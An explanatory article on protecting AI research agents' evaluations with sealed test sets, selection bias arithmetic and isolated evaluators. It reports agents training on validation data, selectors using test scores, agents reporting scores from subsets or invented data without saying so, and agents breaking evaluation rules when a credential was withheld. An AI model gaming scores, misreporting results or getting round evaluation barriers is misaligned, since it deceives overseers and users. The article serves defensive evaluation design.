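# Sealed test sets and separate evaluators for AI research agents

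## Why an agent's best score overstates its result

An AI research agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that proposes methods, writes and runs experiments, and revises the methods based on the results. Most of these agents work on machine learning. They edit the code that trains a model, train the model, and receive a score for how well it does on a set of test items. After many rounds, they report the method with the best score. That score tends to overestimate how well the method will do on new data, even when the agent doesn't cheat and the scoring software works correctly. Two safeguards address this problem. A sealed test set is data that influences no choices until the search is over, and a separate evaluator is a scoring process that the agent can neither query nor inspect.

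### The loop and its data

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a small example for a general audience. In autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent may change only one file to improve a single metric, and each experiment has a fixed time limit. Karpathy ran it for two days on the training code of a small language model. In 700 experiments, it found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied them to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. This is a mild check on the search, since the agent had not tuned anything on the larger model.

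Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, formalize the same loop. In each of T rounds, the agent modifies a training script, trains a model, gets feedback on it and uses that feedback to decide what to try next. At the end, it reports its best model ĥ and that model's measured loss R̂(ĥ), where a lower loss is better. The true loss R(ĥ) is the average loss over all the data that the same source could produce. The gap R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) is positive when the report overstates the model's performance.

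A careful set-up divides the data into four parts.

| Set | Purpose | What the agent gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fitting the model | All of the data |
| Search set (many papers call it the validation set) | Scoring each candidate while the search runs | A score for each candidate |
| Selection set | Choosing among finished candidates after the search | Nothing while the search runs |
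| Sealed set (also lockbox) | The confirmatory run: one evaluation of a frozen method under rules fixed beforehand | Nothing before that run |

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent they built at Meta that uses all four sets. They split the labelled data into training (80%), search (10%) and selection (10%) sets, and keep a separate test set hidden from the agents and the software that directs them. The word "lockbox" comes from brain research. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues proposed "lock box" in *I Tried a Bunch of Things* because scientists were using "held-out data" and "test set" in incompatible senses.

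The sealed set is still needed even though the search never touched the selection set, because using the selection set to pick a winner inflates the winner's score on it. Even among five equally good finalists, the one that scores best on the selection set will look better than it is.

### Three sources of excess

The test items are a sample, so a method may score well because it happens to suit the particular items chosen. The effect is larger when every candidate gets its own random split of the data, because some candidates then also get easier test items. Hambardzumyan and colleagues identify these lucky splits as one way inferior solutions could survive in earlier agents.

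Training is also random, so changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, changes the result even if the code stays the same. A lucky seed is a source of error when the claim is that one method is better than another, and fresh test items will not expose it unless someone trains the model again. When the claim is only about one trained model, the luck is a real property of that model and will carry over to new data. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes a parallel distinction for systems that rewrite an agent's prompts and tools. It splits the variance of a score into σ², the noise from evaluating one fixed product again, and τ², the differences in true quality between products of separate runs. Only σ² matters when judging one fixed product against a reference, but both matter when comparing two methods.

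Some agent software guards against lucky seeds. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of agent teams for long experiments, accepts an improvement outright only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation between runs of the same code. It reruns smaller improvements with a new seed and accepts them only if both runs beat the current best.

The third source of overstatement is that the method comes to fit peculiarities of the search data. For example, a few items may have wrong labels, or one kind of item may be more common than it will be in use. An agent that keeps adjusting its method in response to scores will tend to keep changes that exploit such accidents. Powell and colleagues describe the same mechanism in human analysts, who check the accuracy, find it too low, change the analysis and retest on the same data. They call the result over-hyping and regard it as typically unintentional. Cross-validation,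 which rotates the data through training and testing roles, does not prevent this, because every rotation uses the same data set with the same noise.

Lucky items and fitted methods both arise because the search set is finite, and they are easy to confuse. The search scores affect only the selection of a lucky method, whereas a fitted method has been adapted to them throughout its development. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, report that Schröder and colleagues made this distinction in experiments on automated tuning, and that larger validation sets reduced the excess from selection while the excess from adaptation could persist.

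### The best of 150

The excess from selection alone is easy to calculate. If a method with a true accuracy of 80% is tested on 1,000 items, the standard error (the typical distance between measured and true accuracy) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. When one method is scored once, its score is about as likely to be too high as too low.

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and their errors are independent. The agent has found no improvement, but it still has a highest score to report. On average, that score exceeds 80% by a number of standard errors equal to about the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of methods. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this maximum as 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. For K = 150 it is about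 2.65, and 2.65 standard errors come to about 3.3 points. The agent therefore reports 83.3% on average for a method whose true accuracy is 80%. This upward error from reporting the highest of many scores is called selection bias.

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials. Four candidates give 1.3 points, sixteen give 2.2, and a thousand would give about 4.1. Four times as many test items would halve each figure. (A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), gives 3.17 in place of 2.65 and would put the excess at 4 points. As Hu and Tang note, it holds only for large K.)

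Real candidates differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation equal to the standard error. By Hu and Tang's formula, the best of 150 will then score about 4.7 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real. The agent did well to choose that candidate, but the score is still 2.4 points too high.

Many agents work step by step and keep a change whenever it beats the current best score, so noise can make a harmful change look like an improvement. If a change lowers true accuracy by exactly one standard error of the comparison, it will still appear to be a gain about one time in six, and the agent will keep it. In those cases the measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the agent records an average gain of about half a standard error instead of a loss of one.

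### Methods that fail on the same items

The figure of 3.3 points was calculated as if the methods' errors were independent, but the errors of related methods are not. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a widely used benchmark of labelled photographs. If the classifiers' errors were independent, two of them would be both right or both wrong on an average of 62% of the images, given their accuracies, but the actual average was 85%.

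Agreement of this kind shrinks selection bias, because only the items on which two methods differ can separate their scores. An easy draw of items raises the scores of similar methods together and leaves little spread for the agent to pick from. With 150 copies of one method, all the scores are the same and there is no selection bias. If every pair of methods differs on a share d of the n items, √(d/2n) replaces the standard error in the calculation above. Independent errors at 80% accuracy give a d of 32% and the same 3.3 points as before. The excess falls to 2.3 points if each pair agrees on 85% of the items, and to 1.3 points if each pair agrees on 95%. An agent whose trials are all small edits of one script is probably nearer to these lower figures. The luck that the methods share remains, but on a fresh test set it is as likely to be bad as good.

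### Fixed lists and adaptive searches

All of this arithmetic assumes that the candidates could have been listed before any were scored. An adaptive search has no such list, since each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. A test on 1,000 items can return 1,001 different scores, so the agent could have tried up to 1,001 different second candidates and about a million different third ones. Putting K = 150 into the formula counts the methods that ran but ignores that the choice of those 150 depended on the test scores.

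The difference can be large. An agent could submit random guesses, keep those that happened to score above average, and combine them by majority vote. The combined guess would score well on the test set but no better than chance on fresh data. Mania and colleagues note that such a strategy can produce a bias of order √(k/n) after k submissions on a test set of n examples, compared with √(log k/n) for a list of k submissions fixed in advance.

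Ordinary searches seldom look like this, and Bertran and colleagues found that search and held-out scores stayed close in normal runs on eight data sets. The search may also limit its own overstatement. Once a lucky method becomes the one to beat, later methods have to exceed its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, and found that changes accepted later in a run overstated their gains by less than their model implied for fresh data. Lock-in could also keep out real improvements. Hu and Tang offer no formula for the net effect on a reused search set, and conclude that it has to be measured on held-out data. In their runs, the final overstatement ranged from 1 to 20 points, depending mostly on the size of the search set.

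### What changes with agents

Human researchers have had this problem for as long as they have tuned methods to data, but agents do far more tuning. Karpathy's 700 experiments in two days are already a modest number. When the company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model to a target loss in as few steps as possible, the agents made about 10,000 runs.

Agents also work in parallel and share what they find. The system of Hambardzumyan and colleagues has eight workers that write their results to a central database. Whenever a worker is free, the software gives it an earlier solution to improve, favouring those that rank high on the search set. At the setting they used, the top solution in a population of 100 is 32 times as likely as the 51st to be chosen. A solution that scored well by luck for one worker can therefore become the starting point for the other seven.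 Their later successes are not independent replications, because all eight workers share one search set and its chance quirks.

Powell and colleagues complain that published methods typically omit the steps by which analysts optimised their analysis, so a reader cannot tell how much they tried. With agents, a reader can at least count the trials if the software logs every run and the logs are released, as Prime Intellect did with its roughly 10,000 logs.

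### Honest bias and gaming

In the example of the 150 methods, the agent did nothing wrong, since it saw only scores, the scores were correct, and it reported the highest. An agent can also game the score, raising it by some route other than a better method. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", the agents often trained on those examples, and large gaps appeared between their results on the validation and held-out data. Agents that report their own scores can game the report. Accidents can also inflate scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug in evaluation code that produced perfect scores whatever the data, after which the search could make no further progress.

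Some cases fall between honest bias and gaming. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains reported in papers on self-improving agents and found that many came from shortcuts in the evaluation, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. Adding one sentence of instructions typically recovered 90% of the gain. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. This can happen without any agent intending it. A trick that raises the score on almost every item is much easier to distinguish from noise than a small real improvement, so a search that keeps whatever scores higher will readily find it.

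These problems need different safeguards. Fresh data removes selection bias, and so does a sealed set that nobody has used to choose. Preventing training on the test items requires a barrier between the agent and those items. Neither safeguard stops the answer-format trick, which would also raise the score on a sealed set marked by the same faulty grader, so somebody has to fix the grader. Even the strictest barrier around the evaluator would not have changed the 3.3 points.

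## What makes a test set sealed

A test set is sealed if it has influenced no choice made before the confirmatory run, regardless of who holds the file. The choices that count are the method, the seed, the metric, when to stop the search and which results to report. A researcher can unseal a test set without reading any of its items. For example, a researcher who trains one method with five seeds, scores all five models on the test set and reports the best has used the test set to choose the seed. Watching the test score during a search and stopping at its peak uses the test set to choose the stopping time.

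Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a score on held-out data is an accurate estimate only if the model is independent of that data. This means the researcher would have ended up with the same model if different test items had been drawn from the same source.

A use of the sealed set is any computation on it whose result can reach a person or program that makes a later choice. Computing a test score is a use if the developer reads the score in a log, but not if the score stays in a file that no person or program opens until the search is over. The software of Hambardzumyan and colleagues computes test scores during the search but does not pass them to the agents or to the program that directs the agents, so the test set stays sealed during the search.

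Test data can also influence a method without anyone computing a score. In a Caltech lecture, Abu-Mostafa describes an analyst who forecasts the dollar against the pound from the previous 20 days of changes. The analyst normalises all the data, splits it at random, then trains on one part and tests on the other. Normalising means shifting and rescaling the numbers to a standard mean and spread. Because the analyst computes these from all the data, the training inputs contain some information about the test data. An agent that receives a file prepared this way can't undo the damage, however carefully somebody guards the test set afterwards. Powell and colleagues similarly warn that pilot analyses run before the split can shape the range of settings people later search. The test set therefore has to be sealed before anyone normalises or explores the data.

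### The lockbox

The lockbox that Powell and colleagues propose for brain research is a part of the data that the analyst removes at the start and doesn't touch until every setting is final. The analyst then opens it once and publishes the result beside the results from the tuning data, even though it will probably look worse. If the result disappoints and the analyst wants to try something else, they need a new lockbox of data that was either freshly collected or also set aside at the beginning. They can't reshuffle the old data and draw a new lockbox from it, because they have already learned from all of it.

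To show what goes wrong otherwise, Powell and colleagues ran two simulations on recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of 24 people, who had watched streams of letters containing one or two digits. The classifiers had to tell from the recording whether the stream contained one digit or two. They shuffled the labels beforehand, so the labels had no real relationship to the recordings. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing.

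The first simulation imitates a single choice from a fixed list. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers put 12 people's data in the lockbox and tried 40 configurations on the other 12 (four kinds of classifier with ten settings each), using cross-validation throughout. The winning configurations averaged 0.516 on the data used to choose them and 0.500 on the lockbox. Configurations picked at random scored about as low as the winners did on the lockbox, so the extra 0.016 came from selecting the winners.

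Even an excess as small as 0.016 can be enough to support a false finding. In one repetition, which the researchers picked by hand as an illustration, the winner seemed to detect the digits well after they had left the screen. Working memory researchers look for this pattern, and it passed a significance test, but it did not appear when the winner was run on the lockbox.

The second simulation is closer to what a research agent does. A program started with ten random weightings of 64 frequency bands, kept the one that scored best, and altered it at random to make ten new ones. It repeated this for 400 generations, trying about 4,000 weightings per run. In all 16 runs, the final weighting scored significantly above chance on the data that had guided the search. One of the 16 final weightings also scored significantly above chance on the lockbox, which held 15% of the trials. The data contained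 no real effect, so a 5% significance threshold would produce 0.8 such results on average.

The researchers in this simulation scored the lockbox after every generation, which they describe as a strong violation of the lockbox principle that they allowed for the sake of the demonstration. Under the definition by influence, the lockbox was still sealed, because none of its scores affected the search. It would not have been sealed if somebody had stopped each run at the generation with the best lockbox score. The stricter rule, that the lockbox may be opened only once, still has a practical advantage, because an outsider can check that a file was opened once much more easily than that 400 scores influenced nobody.

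Powell and colleagues compare the lockbox with blind analysis and nested cross-validation. In a blind analysis, the analyst tunes on data with scrambled labels, perhaps with an artificial signal added, and unscrambles them only when the settings are final. Nested cross-validation, in effect a series of lockboxes, sets aside one portion of the data, tunes on the rest, tests on the portion set aside, and then starts afresh with another portion. For a research agent, this would mean rerunning the whole search for each portion, with no memory of the earlier searches. Since each search may end with a different method, the average score would describe the agent's way of searching rather than any single method. Powell and colleagues point out that the lockbox reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it. They recommend it where people do part of the tuning by hand or care about the settings that tuning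 produces.

### Sets that resemble a sealed set

A search set is easiest to mistake for a sealed one when its labels are hidden. The agent can't see the answers or train on the items, but it sees a score after each attempt, and everything it tries next may depend on that score. Competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, have both kinds of set. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) analysed over one hundred of these competitions. Contestants repeatedly measured their progress on one hidden set, which determined a public ranking. A separate hidden set was used only once, to determine the final ranking. Only this second set is sealed, although contestants can read neither.

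Each team's score on the final set is an unbiased estimate of how well its method performs, because the team built the method without that set. But picking the winner by these scores uses the final set for selection, so measuring how good the winning method is would require a fresh set.

To measure how far the search score overstates performance on the same kind of data, the sealed items have to come from the same source as the search items. A test set from another source may well be sealed, but it shows whether the gain carries over to other data, which is often what users care about more. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, had agents choose training examples for a language model and scored each choice on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest. They kept other contests and problem collections out of the search. In one configuration,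 the agents' choice beat a random selection of examples by 13.3 points on AIME 2024, or four of its 30 problems, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The advantage was the same on AIME 2025. It was 2.6 points on MATH-500, another collection of problems, but the random selection already scored 87.6% there, which left little room for improvement. The MATH-500 result alone might have suggested that most of the gain was overfitting, and the AIME 2025 result alone that none of it was.

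Private benchmarks that many teams query are a mixed case. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles for AI systems, has public tasks, 120 semi-private tasks for intermediate leaderboard scores, and 120 private tasks for final scoring (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, also tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending the tasks to the model companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to retain any data, acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, and releases a new version about once a year.

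The agreements protect the tasks but don't stop people from learning from the scores. A company can see how its last model did and whose approach did better, and adjust its next model accordingly. Even a team that submits only once may be building on published methods that became popular because they scored well on that benchmark. This influence is less direct than tuning and probably weaker. New versions of the benchmark reduce both kinds of influence for a while.

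### When the selector sees the test scores

A test set is not sealed if the program that decides which experiments to report sees the test scores, even if the agent that designs the experiments never does, because the content of the report then depends on the test set. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether this happens in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research from the idea to the finished paper.

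The researchers invented a task so that no language model could have seen it in training. A classifier has to work out which sequences of coloured shapes satisfy a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. For each system, the researchers collected 20 research projects and took from each one five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each group, inverting the test scores but leaving the training and validation scores unchanged, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. They gave both versions to the system's own selection component ten times per project, for a total of 200 selections per version.

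A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions. The table gives the percentage of selections that went to each candidate.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
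| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Both selectors used the test scores. After the inversion, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score almost half the time. It had never chosen that candidate before. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less and still favoured the candidate with the best validation score. It also uses the chosen experiment as the starting point for further improvements, so the test scores can influence the search as well as the report.

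The experiment shows that test scores influence the selectors, but it does not estimate how much this inflates published results. Candidates whose test scores run exactly opposite to their validation scores are rare in practice, and when the two agree, it makes little difference which one the selector uses. The 200 selections are ten repetitions on each of 20 projects, so they provide less information than 200 separate projects would. It is reasonable to prefer a method that does well on test data, but it is wrong to then report that same test score as if it had not been used to choose the method.

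Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems peeked at the test data during development. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method developed without the test data couldn't be expected to score above 80% or 70%. They found no peeking in 20 runs of each system, but the check would miss mild cases. Several of Agent Laboratory's methods scored around 50%, so peeking could have raised their scores by ten points and still left them well below those limits.

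A few scores did exceed the ceiling, including three of 100% by The AI Scientist v2. This happened because the systems had evaluated their methods on a subset of the data or on data they had made up, sometimes without mentioning it in the paper. Luo and colleagues found this in five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs and two of Agent Laboratory's. A sealed set doesn't help a reader if the agent can report a score from another set instead.

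The choice of metric was arbitrary but not opportunistic. The researchers offered two equally valid metrics and added label errors that lowered one more than the other. When the metric that gives more weight to varied shapes came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less flattering. This is a poor way to choose a metric, but it doesn't break the seal, because the choice didn't depend on the scores.

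Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects for four faults: selection on test scores, leaked test data, misused metrics and badly chosen benchmarks. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selection on test scores, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, because the logs contain experiments that the paper leaves out.

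The audit is still weak, because overall it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects even with the logs and code. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty. The researchers had also planted some of the faults by hand, including leaked test data, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Both systems are old by now, and the percentages can't be carried over to current agents. The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code in these tests, in place of a model withdrawn in August 2025. But the flaw was that the scaffold gave the selector the test scores, and it would still do so with a stronger model. A simple repair is to keep the test set from the agents. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the researchers fixed the test split before the agents started and gave them only the remaining data. Afterwards they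 identified each agent's best reported model by a mechanical rule that ignored test performance, retrained it where necessary and scored it on the untouched test set.

### Developers, finalists and public data

A developer can break the seal as easily as a program can, for example by running an agent, looking at its sealed score, editing the prompt and running the agent again on the same task. The second agent starts with an empty memory and has never seen the test set, but its prompt depends on the first agent's score on that set. The University of Cambridge course handbook *dataset splits* gives the general rule that anyone who might alter the experimental conditions after the first test needs a separate development set. For an agent, the conditions include the prompt, the tools and the time limit. Ding and colleagues apply the same principle to their own system. If held-out results guide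 a later revision, those results become part of the search, and the revision needs fresh held-out data.

*HydroJEV* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks and faults in water networks, shows what it takes to follow this rule. The researchers froze the design of each of the study's four rounds before generating that round's sealed data, analysed the data once, and from then on treated it as development data. For each round, they also listed which earlier results the design had been exposed to. After the main results were in, they had seven language models answer the second round's questions, and they recorded that exposure too. The four rounds used up almost 1,300 sealed test cases. The researchers could generate new ones as needed, which isn't possible for someone working with medical records.

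A result can also stop being sealed, less obviously, when people who have seen the sealed scores write a selection rule that uses only development scores. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had language models write a scaffold for playing puzzle games and then revise it twice. Five development games provided feedback, and twenty held-out games had no part in the revisions. On the held-out games, the two revisions raised the average score by 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no improvement. The researchers then tried keeping whichever version had scored best on the development games. This gave a gain of 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, which excludes zero. But they wrote the rule after tabulating the held-out scores, and they label it post hoc. The rule is an obvious one, so the bias is probably small.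 Still, only the 2.80-point gain is a sealed result, and it does not establish that the revisions help.

A test set can be sealed for one claim but not for another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a held-out benchmark to pick a finalist from the leading methods, so they describe it as a validation set for that choice. The held-out score was still a fair test of the method at the top of the search leaderboard, because that method had not been picked using the benchmark.

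Lehmann and Vahdati's twenty games were sealed against the revisions, but they were public, so the language models' training data may have included the games or descriptions of how to solve them. Such exposure would tend to raise the scores of both the original and revised scaffolds, so it casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on the gain of 2.80 points. Some of the gain could still come from memory if a revision first led a model to use what it remembered of a game.

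## Keeping the test data and the evaluator out of the agent's reach

For a test set to stay sealed and its scores to be meaningful, the computer system in which the agent runs must prevent the agent from reading the test set or altering the scores. Telling the agent in the prompt not to open the test folder is not enough, because the agent can still open it.

Telling an agent to stay away from the test data is weak protection over a long search, even if the agent almost always obeys. If it overlooked or misread the instruction in one experiment out of a thousand, the chance of at least one lapse over the 700 experiments that Karpathy's agent ran would be 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. An agent can lapse without intending to cheat, for example by coming across the test labels while searching the disk for a missing data file.

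In *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of eight machine-learning research problems, the researchers protected the evaluation files differently for each of three agents. They told The AI Scientist in its prompt not to modify the files, and restored the originals before every evaluation. AIDE can edit only one file, so they kept the evaluation code in another. For Claude Code, a general coding agent, they made the files readable and executable but not writable, and blocked the operations that would have changed those permissions. The prompt is the weakest of these measures, and it is almost redundant because restoring the files undoes any change before the next evaluation. None of these measures keeps the files secret. Claude Code could still read them, which is acceptable for code that computes a metric but not for test labels.

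An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents use memory across sessions, found that agents could read outside their assigned folder, where the hidden answers were. The researchers now keep the answers, reference solutions and logs out of the container. If the isolation fails to start, the run records a failure instead of continuing with an unprotected agent. The container still needs a network connection to reach the language model. The prompt tells the agent not to make its own network calls, but nothing enforces this, so the researchers claim isolation only for the files.

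### Building the workspace

An agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is usually a container. A container has its own file system and starts from an image, a stored template with the operating system, software and task files. The agent can access everything in the image throughout the run, so whoever builds the image decides what the agent can read.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose builders put the answers where the agent could read them. The task is from AutoLab, a collection of 36 research and engineering tasks, and requires the agent to train the smallest neural network that exceeds a set accuracy on held-out positions from the game Connect-3. The build script wrote those positions and their labels into the agent's own image. The scoring program then loaded the agent's file and compared its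 predictions for the positions with the same labels, so a submission could have earned full marks without learning anything about the game.

Shao and colleagues found no evidence that the agent they examined had used the labels, and they do not consider its score inflated. Their fix is to generate the held-out positions inside an isolated judging step and keep them there. The agent's image should contain no held-out inputs or labels, or anything computed from them.

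Computed values are easy to overlook. Another AutoLab task asks for a fast program that joins two tables in memory. Its builders ran a reference program in advance and stored the expected number of matches and a checksum where the agent could read them. The agent again wrote a genuine program. The fix is to compute these values only in the judging environment. Altogether, 24 of the 36 tasks had a weakness of this kind. In eight, the agent could read something the task was meant to withhold, and in eleven the scoring was flawed.

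Test files deleted at the end of a build remain in the container image, because each build step adds a layer and the earlier layers still contain them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found identifiers of hidden tests in the layers of images that had already been through a round of repairs. The researchers follow a much stricter build procedure than usual. They install software from a fixed offline collection of about 3,000 packages, cut each project's version history back to the starting point, and never add the reference solution. A script then checks a fresh container for leftover versions, altered files and credentials, and a separate checklist covers what a script can miss, such as files in the temporary folder.

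The researchers tie each task to the digest of its image, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. Rebuilding an image from the same instructions can change its contents, so the check results hold only for the image with that digest.

Some tasks need a working database, which may contain the answers along with the material the agent is supposed to use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build and improve other agents, provides a reduced copy during development, without any record that an evaluation case touches. The full database appears only in the evaluation environment. The exception is a task on customer records, whose answers are totals and other aggregates over ordinary records. For that task, the benchmark provides the whole database and withholds the questions.

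### The evaluator's side of the wall

The evaluator belongs in a second container or on a second machine. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a team at ByteDance ran agents on 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each. The agent's container holds the task materials and tools for local testing, while a judge container holds the hidden cases. A server outside both containers passes submissions along, checks that they are authorised and enforces waiting times. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also score candidates in a separate container and return only the score.

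The ByteDance system also takes a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals, scores it on the hidden cases and records the result without showing it to the agent. This lets the researchers follow the agent's progress without giving it more information about the hidden cases. The agent can also request scores itself, and those do reveal information about the hidden cases, however well the containers are separated.

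In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the server that runs the task can access the agent's workspace, but the agent can't directly access the server's files. For one group of tasks, the agent names the file it wants to submit and the server copies it, so the agent never needs permission to write to a folder that the evaluator uses.

The agent's container can rarely be cut off from the network completely, because the language model that drives the agent usually runs elsewhere. In the same study, the traffic goes through a proxy that permits connections only to the addresses the model service needs. This restriction does not cover the task server, which may use the internet itself or offer the agent internet access as an action. Auditors should count the server's internet access as the agent's own.

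Network rules matter as much as file permissions when the answers are public. Shao and colleagues found 352 traces (records of single runs) with misleading scores in the audits where they could judge every trace. In 303 of these (86%), the agent had used a publicly available answer, which a separate evaluator would not have prevented. Only 42 involved withheld information that the agent could read or a flaw in the scoring. The proportions would differ elsewhere, since by the study's counts 331 of the 352 traces came from one benchmark of scientific research tasks, where agents mostly found the source papers and copied their solutions.

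The evaluator's network access also needs restrictions, because the labels could leak through an open connection. An evaluator that compares predictions with labels doesn't need the internet and can refuse every connection except those from the server that forwards submissions.

### The Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these measures and reports how well they worked. A coding agent has 12 or 24 hours to write a second agent, which must then solve test problems in mathematics, science, contest programming, software repair or work at a computer terminal. The coding agent works in one container, and the answers to the development and test problems are in the private file system of another. During development, the coding agent can submit the second agent any number of times, and the evaluation service runs it on the development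 problems and returns limited feedback.

The second container also hosts a proxy for all calls to language models. The program may use only an assigned model, up to a quota. A program that secretly called a stronger model would score higher without being better designed. The proxy enforces the quota and logs the calls, and a scanner checks the program's code for connections to forbidden addresses.

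A single service holds the answers to both the development and test problems, but it scores a program on the test problems only if the request includes a secret key. The key is in a verification script that the system copies into the coding agent's container only after development has ended, so until then the agent has no key to steal or misuse.

After each run, an auditing agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 checks the logs and submitted code for violations. It flagged five of the 117 runs, including one with GPT-5.3-Codex on the mathematics problems. The program from that run solved 1.7% of the test problems, while those from the same model's two other runs solved 25% and 38%. Lu and colleagues report that the isolation, the key and the proxy stopped every attempt, and that no flagged run raised its test score by cheating.

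That conclusion covers only the attempts that the auditor detected. To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues compared its verdicts with a person's on eight runs, and they agreed on all eight. With so few runs, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

The eight runs are also good evidence that a barrier has to work without the agent's cooperation. Lu and colleagues first told the agents to look for weaknesses in the evaluation system, and the models almost always refused. The researchers then withheld the credential that the submitted program needed to call its language model, without suggesting that the agent should cheat. Seven of the eight runs produced clear violations, and in the eighth the agent still wrote a valid program. A model's refusal to attack a system on request is a poor guide to how it will behave when it is prevented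 from doing the task in the permitted way.

The two containers keep the coding agent away from the answers, but they provide less protection against the program it writes. The evaluation service loads and runs that program in the container that holds the answers, so another barrier has to separate the program from the answers.

### Handing over to the final test

At the end of the search, the Meta-Agent Challenge puts the secret key in the container where the agent has been working, so the key is safe only if nothing the agent started is still running. *AppSci-Bench* removes this dependence. It saves a snapshot of the agent's files, halts the agent's container, stops the simulator and dismantles the development environment before starting the evaluation environment. The new environment reuses the old one's name and network address, so the submitted program can reach it without any changes.

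*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, follows a simpler version of the same principle. Its pipeline brings the evaluation material into the sandbox, or calls on it, only after the agent has finished. But the developers have published everything, including the grading tests and reference solutions, so the delay protects the tests only from an agent that cannot download them and whose model was not trained on them. The delay is a much stronger safeguard for data that has never been public.

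Test questions can also leave the system through the submitted program. If the program is an agent, it has to send each question to a language model. Lu and colleagues ran a model on a dedicated processor for the mathematics, science and contest programming problems, so those questions did not have to go to an outside company. For software repair and terminal work they used commercial services, which received some of the test material. This exposure matters little here because the problems come from public benchmarks, but anyone testing on confidential data would need to run the model locally or have an agreement with the provider.

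### What earlier runs leave behind

An agent that starts with a fresh container can still learn about the test from a previous agent. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, encountered this problem at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They had built an agent called Albert to discover the laws of invented worlds by designing experiments with simulated instruments. In early runs, agents could sometimes see old logs and shared working folders, and some tried to read about previous attempts instead of running new experiments.

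Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating. Old logs are useful evidence, which a capable agent looks for. It still damages the benchmark, because a run that benefits from an earlier run's discoveries is no longer an independent trial. In a second benchmark, on alloy design, they made 50 attempts with each model and configuration. If the scores of 50 runs had an average correlation of only 0.1, their mean would be as uncertain as the mean of about eight independent runs, by the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of runs and ρ is the average correlation.

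ARIA now isolates each run and restricts its memory. In some alloy experiments, the researchers let memory pass from one run to the next to test whether it helps. To keep answers from carrying over, a filter removes exact parameter values but leaves general advice, such as checking a promising but noisy result.

A filter of this kind would not be enough for a sealed set. A note that simpler models did better on the final test contains no parameter values, but it still steers the next agent toward simpler models, so the sealed set has influenced a choice. The only safe rule is to keep sealed results out of any memory that a later search can read, and to keep the logs of the final evaluation out of every folder that the system attaches to a new run.

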